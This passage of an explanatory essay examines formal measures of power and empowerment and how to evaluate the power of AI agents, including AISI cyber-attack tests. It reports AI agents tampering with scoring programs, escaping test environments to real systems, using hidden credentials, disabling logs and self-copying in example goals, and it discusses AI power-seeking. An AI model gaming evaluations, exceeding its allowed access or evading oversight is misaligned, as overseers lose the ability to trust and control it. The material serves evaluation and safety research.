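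Higher individual power therefore guarantees a higher minimum level of goal revelation. But the next two examples show that a person can have a lot of empowerment with no goal revelation, or a lot of goal revelation with no chance of success.

### A board of useless switches

Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and a robot controls what responds to the person. The robot can make the doors work, or it can block them and turn on a board of seven switches that do nothing except flip. The person has three steps.

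With the switches on, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 options a step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible trajectories. With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and stay there, or never enter one, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories.

| | Switches work, doors blocked | Doors work, switches dead |
|---|---|---|
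| Empowerment | log₂ 512 = 9 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would turn on the switches and leave the person unable to enter any room. More time makes this worse, because with ten steps the switches give the person 30 bits of empowerment and the doors give 5.36.

Counting only final states, as in the original definition, doesn't help. Three steps are enough to put the board into any of 64 patterns (6 bits), while the doors allow only five final positions (2.32 bits). The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, which would raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits. But this wouldn't get them into the room, because the robot's behaviour in this example doesn't depend on the board.

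We can fault empowerment here only because we know that nobody cares about the pattern of switches. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal to stop anyone from tampering with the list of goals, but each pattern of switches would then be a goal. If we ignore delay, the board would give the person 6 bits of individual power and the doors only 2.32, the same values as for empowerment. An AI system would therefore have the same reason to turn on the switches. Individual power avoids this mistake only if the list of goals leaves out the patterns.

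### A machine with its buttons swapped

Goal revelation doesn't depend on whether people get what they want, though it might seem a better target for an assistant than empowerment because it is 0 for the board of switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the problem with an interface for two goals, which we can think of as another drinks machine. It pours the drink on the label 90% of the time and otherwise pours nothing. When a drink comes out, the observer knows which one the person wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

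Suppose someone swaps the wiring, so that the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea. The person still presses the tea button when they want tea and the coffee button when they want coffee. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. The person's chance of getting the right drink falls from 90% to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

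Empowerment is 0.9 bits for both machines, since the two buttons are as easy to tell apart as before. Any other measure that depends only on how well results distinguish between goals or actions will also be equal for both. An assistant that maximised one of these measures would have no reason to prefer a correctly wired machine. Reddy and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the keys of an assistive device. Their remedy assumes that people give less consistent commands when the controls are unintuitive.

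The fall to 0% assumes the person never adapts. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get the right drink 90% of the time. The swap wouldn't change POWER, because the best plan already allows for the wiring. As with the keypad, the verdict depends on whether we count a plan the person doesn't have yet. People would work out a drinks machine after a cup or two, but they might never work out a complicated system whose effects take years to appear.

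### How often the measures agree

Both examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. In each state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce it.

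The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Most of what the observer failed to learn was due to chance in the outcomes. A smaller part came from the states, about a third of the total, in which the same action was best for two different goals.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best of the 50 in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip. That understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

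However, they warn that the simulation's design favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so the simulation has nothing like the useless switches, and no outcomes are swapped. Adding either could reduce the agreement to zero. Rankings also agreed less with more actions and outcomes, and the real world has far more of both. The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect that empowerment could stand in for individual power in a real system.

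### When individual power is greater than empowerment

In the simulation, average individual power was 1.228 bits, about twice the average empowerment, although the inequalities may seem to put individual power below empowerment. Heitzig and Potham had already proved a result that explains this. Individual power is at least as great as empowerment if a person makes a single choice, the possible goals are the individual outcomes, ζ is 1 and the person always picks the best action.

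The two results are compatible because the lower limit in the inequalities is the floor, which is calculated from individual power but can be much smaller. The first drinks machine pours the wrong drink 10% of the time, so a person has a 90% chance of getting whichever drink they want. With ζ = 1, their individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, while the floor, goal revelation and empowerment are all 0.53 bits. Individual power is higher because it is lowered only by the 10% of attempts that fail. Empowerment is also lowered by the observer's uncertainty about whether the drink that comes out is one of the failures.

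With ζ above 1, individual power can be lower than empowerment. The customer choosing between two coin tosses has 1 bit of empowerment but, with ζ = 2, 0 bits of individual power. Heitzig and Potham show that their inequality still holds for any ζ of 1 or more if we subtract a penalty from the quantity whose maximum defines empowerment. The penalty is ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. For the customer, it is 1 bit, which reduces empowerment to 0 as well. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar results hold when people make a series of choices.

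Their inequality also fails if people make mistakes. A menu of 100 options, each with a certain result, gives anyone log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of empowerment. With ζ = 1, someone about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one has only 4.08 bits of individual power. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as possible and would have no reason to ask for confirmation. The inequalities of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues still hold for this person, because mistakes lower individual power and the floor falls with it.

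## Accounting for how other agents respond

What a person can achieve often depends on what other people do, so a measure of power needs an assumption about how they behave. The travel example makes this easy to miss, because the trains run the same way whatever the traveller wants.

In one game, A and B each pick left or right, and all that matters is whether their picks match. A prefers a match under some goals and a mismatch under others. As in earlier examples, A's rewards for the two outcomes are independent draws between 0 and 1. A's score is the average reward it gets by playing as well as it can.

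| What B does | Chance of a match when A wants one | Chance of a mismatch when A wants one | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks left, and A knows this | 100% | 100% | 2/3 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| Sees A's pick and always picks the opposite | 0% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Sees A's pick, knows what A wants and prevents it | 0% | 0% | 1/3 |

The score of 2/3 is the average of the better of two draws, and 1/3 is the average of the worse. A has the same two moves in every row, so A's power in this game is undefined until we specify how B behaves.

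To block A completely, B has to know A's goal as well as A's pick. If B always picks the opposite, the result is always a mismatch, which satisfies half of A's possible goals. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a person's power alongside a robot, they let the robot respond to the state of the world but not to the person's goal, which it can't observe. The robot can block every goal or favour some over others, but it can't work against the person's particular goal unless their earlier actions have left some sign of it in the state.

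A's knowledge of B also matters. Suppose B always picks left but A doesn't know this. A's POWER is still 2/3, because some plan gets A the outcome it prefers. But if A can only guess, its actor-relative score is 1/2, the same as against an opponent who picks at random.

### POWER with several players

TurnTrout first thought that power among other agents might be the ability to "enforce your will even against the best efforts of the other players", but decided that this wasn't quite right. By that standard almost nobody has much power, since a shopper couldn't buy milk if everyone else in town tried to stop her.

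midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, treat the other players' strategies as part of the situation instead. (midco is the online name of Jacob Stavrianos, who did the work with Turner as his mentor.) Their example is a team project. You can achieve most if your teammates carry out your every instruction, and least if they sabotage whatever you want. Usually they have aims of their own, which partly agree with yours.

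The formal model is a Bayesian game, which works as follows:

1. Each player receives a type, which determines what that player wants. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is.
2. All the players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each player gets a reward that depends on everyone's actions and on the player's own type.

A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have, possibly with some randomness. With everyone's strategies fixed, the POWER of player i is

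POWER_i = the average, over i's types, of the highest expected reward that any of i's actions could earn against the other players' strategies.

As in the single-agent version, the player chooses its best action after learning its goal. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't raise its POWER by playing better. How it plays affects only the other players' POWER, raising or lowering it.

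### When one player's gain is another's loss

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

A player's POWER is the reward its best action would get, so it can't be less than the reward its actual strategy gets. The players' actual rewards add up to c, so their total POWER is at least c. Their total POWER equals c only if every player is already responding as well as possible to the others, for each of its possible goals.

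We can see this by giving A and B opposite aims in the matching game. A gets 1 if the picks match, B gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

| A picks left | B picks left | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, if the other agent keeps playing as before, A can win every round by also playing as before, and B can win every round by switching to right. But they can't both win the same round.

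Stavrianos generalizes the theorem into a principle he calls power-scarcity, that players tend to gain POWER at one another's expense. This is exactly true in a constant-sum game among players who are all in equilibrium, because they always have the same total to share. It can fail in other cases. A gains 0.2 when B slips from the first row into the second and loses 0.2 when B corrects the habit, but B's POWER doesn't change either time.

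In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that total POWER increases as everyone plays worse. He suggested a measure of "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total. TurnTrout thought forcing a varying total to be constant would be misleading, and said that people's naive intuitions about power might be wrong here.

Part of the oddity comes from assuming perfect play. Stavrianos points out that two beginners playing chess both have the power to win, because the best strategy would easily beat either of them. But neither can find that strategy. If we instead score each player by what their own way of playing would earn, the scores in a constant-sum game always add up to c, whether or not the players are in equilibrium. On this actor-relative measure, any gain in such a game is matched by a loss to someone else, and bad play by everyone creates no extra power.

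Few real situations are constant-sum. At the other extreme, all the players have identical rewards, and Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER is then as high as it could be under any behaviour by the others. This can't hold for every set of strategies, because players with shared goals can still settle on a worse arrangement. Suppose two colleagues each get 1 if they both use the new filing system, 0.5 if they both use the old one and 0 if they use different ones. If both use the old one, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5, although it would be 1 if the other used the new system.

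A follow-up, *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a more general relationship between how well players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is. Stavrianos had hoped that such a relationship would show why an AI system with goals unrelated to ours would have reason to compete with humanity for POWER. He told a reader that power-scarcity was still a conjecture for games between the extremes.

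In a note added to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website, Turner has since warned that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals. He now considers this a misconception about training, because rewards shape what a network learns rather than giving it a goal. The theorem still holds for players who maximise their rewards, but whether trained systems do so is a separate question.

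### Friends who defer to one another

Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. A group of friends ordering pizza all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, which is what Tarsney means by absolute power.

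They all have this power at the same time, though they couldn't all use it to order different pizzas. As with the two players who could each win the matching game, each person's power depends on what the others are disposed to do, and adding up everyone's power doesn't tell us what the group could achieve together. A friend could also lose absolute power just because the person next to her became less agreeable.

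Tarsney thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another. I can then get what I want only if you can't prevent it, and vice versa. An agent that seeks power under these conditions also seeks, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves it to later work to establish formally when this happens. The constant-sum theorem covers only complete conflict.

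Even if most goals give an AI system a reason to gain power, whether it also has a reason to take power from people depends on whether their aims conflict with its own and whether either side would give way.

### Gaining power by giving up options

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that people can sometimes gain power by reducing their options. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price for a used car between $5,000 and $10,000. The buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, in a way that the seller can verify. The seller's best move is now to sell for $5,000, so the buyer gets a better deal by giving up the option to pay more.

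This is a problem for any measure that holds the seller's behaviour fixed. The commitment works because the seller responds to it. If the seller were going to ask for $7,500 whatever happened, the commitment would only stop the buyer from getting the car.

We can account for this by fixing how the seller would respond to each thing the buyer might do, instead of fixing a single price. Suppose the car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, and the buyer and seller would settle on $7,500 without a commitment. A buyer who can't make binding commitments gains $2,500, compared with $5,000 for a buyer who can. The ability to commit therefore counts as power before the buyer uses it. Making the commitment doesn't add to that power, just as opening the door doesn't raise the score of an agent that already knows the code.

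The advantage also depends on committing first. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $8,000, the buyer's commitment prevents a sale.

TurnTrout raised a similar case from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who convinces the other that he will tear off his own steering wheel forces the other to swerve. TurnTrout called this a kind of power over other reasoners, but considered it outside the scope of the work on games. The model used in that work can't represent it because all the players move at once, so nobody can react to a commitment.

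### Experiments on small grids

In a series of posts in 2022, Edouard Harris calculated POWER for simulated agents that move around a grid of cells. At each step, an agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Each cell has a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the agent always follows the best plan.

The first experiments had only one agent and varied the layout and the discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.01, POWER depends almost entirely on how many cells the agent can be in after one step. By the n/(n + 1) rule, the corner of an empty three-by-three grid has a POWER of about 3/4, because the agent can stay put or move to either of two neighbours. The centre has a POWER of about 5/6. In a maze, junctions scored highest, followed by corridors and then dead ends. All the junctions scored about the same.

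With a discount rate of 0.99, the highest scores clustered in a few cells near the middle of the maze, which are fairly close to every other cell. The same happened on an irregular grid of 220 cells. Harris took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few places.

The cells' scores differ only slightly, however, because an agent can move back and forth between neighbouring cells. The centre and the corner of the three-by-three grid are two steps apart, so at a discount rate of 0.99 their scores can differ by at most about 0.02. A perfect planner would still prefer the centre, all else being equal, but it wouldn't give up much to get there.

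Harris then put a human and an AI on the grid, with the AI dominant. Even when the agents' final goals didn't conflict, on average they competed over which states were useful to be in. If this holds more widely, agents may get in each other's way even when neither objects to what the other ultimately wants. In the third post, Harris used a more complicated grid and found stronger instrumental effects when the two agents couldn't occupy the same cell.

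These early results come from toy models. Harris agreed with a commenter that the human–AI set-up is a useful model of the limiting case but not of the transition towards it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant can also reduce someone's power without competing with them for anything. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps somebody else. It measures power by empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry into later states.

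The simulations took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal by the shortest route. When either reached a goal, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Neither could walk through boxes, but the assistant could move them.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to pursue one of two objectives: increasing the user's empowerment, or inferring the user's goal and helping with it. Neither objective accounted for the bystander. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

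| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Maximising the user's empowerment therefore disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. More capable assistants weren't always worse. The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones.

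The biggest gap, between 27% and 96%, seems to depend on how each objective models the bystander. The assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allows for some interference. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and learns to freeze the bystander whenever it tries to move near the user.

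They found other causes of disempowerment by watching runs from the layouts where it was greatest. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

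The trapped bystander shows how much the results depend on the comparison. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move the box, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages also count any loss, however small. The layouts aren't representative, because the program that generates them starts the user in a spot where boxes can hem it in.

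The problem from the matching game recurs in how Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment. Their definition holds the trained assistant's behaviour fixed, but they estimate the bystander's empowerment at each moment by simulating the next three steps with everyone else, including the assistant, moving at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has put itself and the boxes, but not what it would do next. If the assistant were ready to block the bystander whichever way the bystander turned, the estimate would not reflect this until the assistant moved.

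Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment overall. An assistant's action is a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. For example, if the assistant takes 10 more trade-off actions than the random assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the bystander loses overall unless other effects add back at least 2 bits. This condition can be used to add up the damage after the fact. Predicting the damage requires knowing which actions the assistant will learn to take, which the researchers acknowledge is hard.

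One possible remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Counting both people equally increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached goals. Yang and colleagues note that no weighting of the two people is obviously correct, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know which actions each one can take.

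In all these experiments the bystander follows a fixed routine and never learns to avoid the assistant, complain about it or bargain with the user. Yang and colleagues leave open whether disempowerment would persist if the bystander could adapt.

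## Measuring the power of a working AI agent

In most of the examples so far, the modeller knows every state and every probability. Nobody has a model like that for an AI agent working on a company's computers. But many agents now take written instructions, so an evaluator can type in a goal and check whether the agent achieves it. If we ignore delay, the share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of the agent's attainment capability for that goal. The evaluator doesn't have to work out in advance which plans the agent could find, because the agent has to find one itself during the test.

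### A procedure, with an example

1. Fix the actor. Record the exact version of the model, the software that connects it to the task (its harness), its tools, and its budget of time, money or tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. Fix the environment. Start every run from the same state, with the same access and with any other agents, such as a security team, behaving in the same way.
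3. List the goals before testing, and give each one a check that doesn't rely on what the agent reports about itself.
4. Run each goal many times.
5. Apply the same checks to runs in which the agent does nothing or pursues a different goal.
6. Report the success rate for each goal, with the number of runs, before calculating any summary.

Many runs are necessary because a few failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An agent that succeeds on 26% of runs still has about a 5% chance of failing ten in a row. For 100 failures in a row to be that likely, its success rate would have to be only about 3%.

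The comparison runs in step 5 help detect when an agent's success is due to luck. If a backup finishes overnight whatever the agent does, an agent told to get the backup finished will have a perfect success rate even though it has no power over the backup.

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on a copy of a company's network. The evaluator runs the agent on each of five goals, ten times with a small token budget and ten times with a large one.

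| Goal | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Find a named document | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Repair a broken program | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get an administrator's password | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switch off the activity log | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Copy itself to an outside computer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | 0.91 bits | 1.49 bits |

Individual power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared rates, which is 1.88 for the small budget and 2.80 for the large one. The network is the same in both columns, so the best plan for each goal is also the same, and only an actor-relative measure changes with the budget.

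Both summaries obscure the bottom row of the goals, where the success rate rises from 0 to 0.1. This rise accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.57 bits gained, because squaring a small rate makes it much smaller. Yet it may be the most important number in the table for a safety team. If the agent can keep trying, and failed attempts have no consequences for it, a 10% chance per attempt becomes an 88% chance over 20 independent attempts. Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliability suits a person who wants to be able to count on something, but not the measurement of a dangerous capability, where one success may be enough to cause harm.

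The summary also depends on the number of runs per goal. With only one run, every measured rate is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and the preference for reliability has no effect. For an agent with the small-budget rates, the sum of squares would then average 2.40 instead of 1.88.

### One network, several agents

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a series of models on the same simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack of 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

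AISI later received a newer checkpoint (another saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. An intruder's POWER on this network is the same in every case.

Ten attempts each is not many. If nine successes were split at random between two equally good versions of Mythos Preview, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also did better on AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had not completed.

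Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview whose cyber abilities were very close to GPT-5.5's. Because this version had the same name as the one Anthropic gave to outside users, people drew conflicting conclusions about the model. Those who concluded from the early version's results that Mythos Preview was nothing special were describing a different actor from the one outside users received.

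The choice of goal also matters here. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by 38%, while the estimated capability for taking over the whole network rose from 0 to 0.3. We could instead make each step a separate goal, but most steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent that got past a single obstacle might attain several new goals at once. Its individual power would then rise as if it had learned to do several different things.

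### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. The agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in another called the Provider Adapter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

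Memory made a similar difference to the agent at the keypad. For Astra, this kind of memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's own harness kept Sol's reasoning and compressed its conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a gap in the same direction.

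So 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct, for different actors. To compare two models, an evaluator should use the same harness for both. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The best harness people could plausibly obtain is more relevant for judging what they could do with a model after its release, even if no rival model has been tested with it.

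### How large a budget to allow

AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a single score doesn't show how much computation the evaluator allowed. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that larger token budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent across seven sets of tests, and that newer models benefited most. AISI found that, until recently, a bigger budget rarely changed the results, because many models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from a mistake, and more tokens only added to the cost.

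In the simulated network attack, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might succeed in more than 3 in 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates time horizons using a set of shorter cyber tasks, for which it allows at most 2.5 million tokens. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI keeps the token limit fixed so that it can compare models released at different times, but says the limit understates what they can do.

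Six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the small budget, and all six every time when AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The set has no tasks hard enough to show where they start to fail.

An evaluator who wants to estimate the upper limit of an agent's power should therefore allow a very large budget, while one who wants to follow a trend should keep the budget constant. Both should report the budget with the result, and a curve of success against budget is better than a single point.

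### What success rates leave out

These tests cover very few goals. AISI has two network simulations, and neither measures how well a model could raise money or win people over. Power is supposed to cover many goals, but we can't tell from a sum over a short list whether an agent has power over things that aren't on the list.

The environments are also easier than real ones in some ways. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result depends on what the defenders do, just as the result of the matching game depends on the other player.

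A failed test may show only that the testers didn't draw out the agent's ability. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the test showed little about how well it could attack the equipment itself. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed the records of 6,390 test runs and found refusals and faults in how agents used their tools. Suppose an agent refuses in 4 of 10 runs and succeeds in 3. Its success rate is 30% overall but 50% in the runs where it tried. Someone who persuaded the agent not to refuse would get a success rate closer to 50%.

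Agents also succeed in ways their testers didn't intend. AISI's list of its published work includes a July 2026 study that found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent solves the task as intended 50 times, gets the answer by tampering with the scoring program 30 times, and fails 20 times. Its success rate is 80% if tampering counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 71% if the evaluator discards those runs. To measure skill at the task, the evaluator should leave out the tampering. But the agent found and used tampering to reach a goal, so a measure of power should include it. Evaluators can avoid choosing between these measures by reporting the three counts separately.

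The description of the environment can also be wrong. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems that their testers had thought they couldn't access.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's text

Any list of goals will be incomplete, so some researchers have tried to measure a language model's influence without one. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates "effective empowerment" from records of what an agent saw and did. Effective empowerment is the average amount of information, in bits, that the agent's present action gives about a later state when the present state is already known.

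Standard empowerment takes the maximum over every way of acting. Effective empowerment uses the agent's actual behaviour, so it doesn't count plans that the agent never finds. But an agent that always took the same action in a given state would score 0, however successful it was, because its action would carry no information. Song and colleagues therefore give their agents many goals so that the agents' behaviour varies. The goals don't appear in the formula, but choosing other goals could change the behaviour and therefore the score.

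Text makes the calculation hard. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, and a method that counted sentences would treat them as two. The estimate avoids this in three steps:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The method learns to tell what really happened later in a run from what happened in other runs. It gives each later observation two scores for how well it fits, one based on the present observation alone and one based on the present observation and the action together.
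3. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many runs, estimates how much information the action adds.

Song and colleagues checked the method on two puzzles small enough for an exact calculation. The correlation between the estimated and exact rankings of states was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. In one puzzle, agents moved around a small grid with boxes. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, the agents' estimated power fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and they performed worse. The world was the same, so the loss of power came entirely from how the agents planned.

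Song and colleagues then tested four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four types of site, models with higher estimated empowerment generally did better at their tasks, but on the shopping site there was no such relationship. They suggest that the obstacle there was reasoning about prices rather than control over the site.

In another experiment, an agent had to log in to manage an online shop. The username and password were on a hidden page, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found and used them in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when an agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. The method had no built-in information that logging in was important. This makes the method attractive for monitoring, because it could flag a gain in access that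 no one had thought to list.

The measure can also be badly wrong. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on customer-service tasks for a shop, and all three succeeded in only 3% to 7% of cases. The smaller models invented various commands that didn't exist, and the system replied with various error messages. Because different actions led to different results, the smaller models scored higher than the largest, even though the error messages, like the board of switches, were useless.

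A different kind of error occurred on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. In 40% of its runs, one Qwen model left the copy and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. The model did poorly at its tasks but scored about as high as two of the other models. Song and colleagues call this score inflated, and it does overstate the model's skill. But an unexpectedly high score would have been a useful warning to someone trying to keep an agent inside a test.

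The method adds only about 5% to the cost of collecting the website runs. It seems best suited to choosing which runs a person should read, while the success rates remain the evidence of what the agent can attain. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the method misses influence that works through other people's beliefs and decisions.

### Estimating what users keep from interaction logs

Records of ordinary use can also provide information about users. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for monitoring whether users lose power to a system after its release. The measure is a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Unlike their other lower bound, it allows goals to overlap, and it doesn't require estimating how people would pursue goals they don't have.

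The logs must first be divided into separate interactions, each with one goal from a list of N. The floor then needs only two numbers:

- P is the share of interactions in which the person gets what they were pursuing.
- K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

If we picked a goal from the list at random, an interaction would satisfy it with probability K/N. The floor measures how far P is from this chance rate:

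floor = P × log₂(P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N))

Suppose there are 10 goals, people get what they want 80% of the time, and an interaction satisfies 2 goals on average. The chance rate is 0.2, and the floor is 0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ ¼ = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits. The most an observer could learn is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

The formula reduces each interaction to whether it satisfied the person's goal. An observer can infer from a success that the goal was probably one of the two or so that the interaction satisfied, and from a failure that it was one of the other eight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ignore everything else in the log, such as timing and the route the person took, so true goal revelation may be much higher.

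| Share who get what they want (P) | Goals satisfied per interaction (K) | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.20 bits |
| 80% | 8 | 0 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| 0% | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| 0% | 9 | 3.32 bits |

In the second row, people do as well as in the first, but only because the system satisfies most goals whatever they ask for. The floor is 0 here, so it distinguishes steering from luck, which individual power does not. The next two rows show why nobody should report the floor alone. People who get what they want half the time and people who never get it have the same floor, because failing every time is also a departure from chance. Anyone using the floor should report P and K/N with it, and treat it as a good result only when P is larger than K/N.

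The result also depends on accurate goal labels. Software can often check whether an interaction satisfied a goal, but someone has to record which goal the person had. If an AI system guesses the goal from what happened, it will tend to pick one that was satisfied, and P will be too high. People may also stop asking for things that never work. Those failures would then disappear from the logs, and P would rise although nobody had gained any power. The formula assumes every goal on the list is equally likely, so an evaluator should check whether some goals have become rare.

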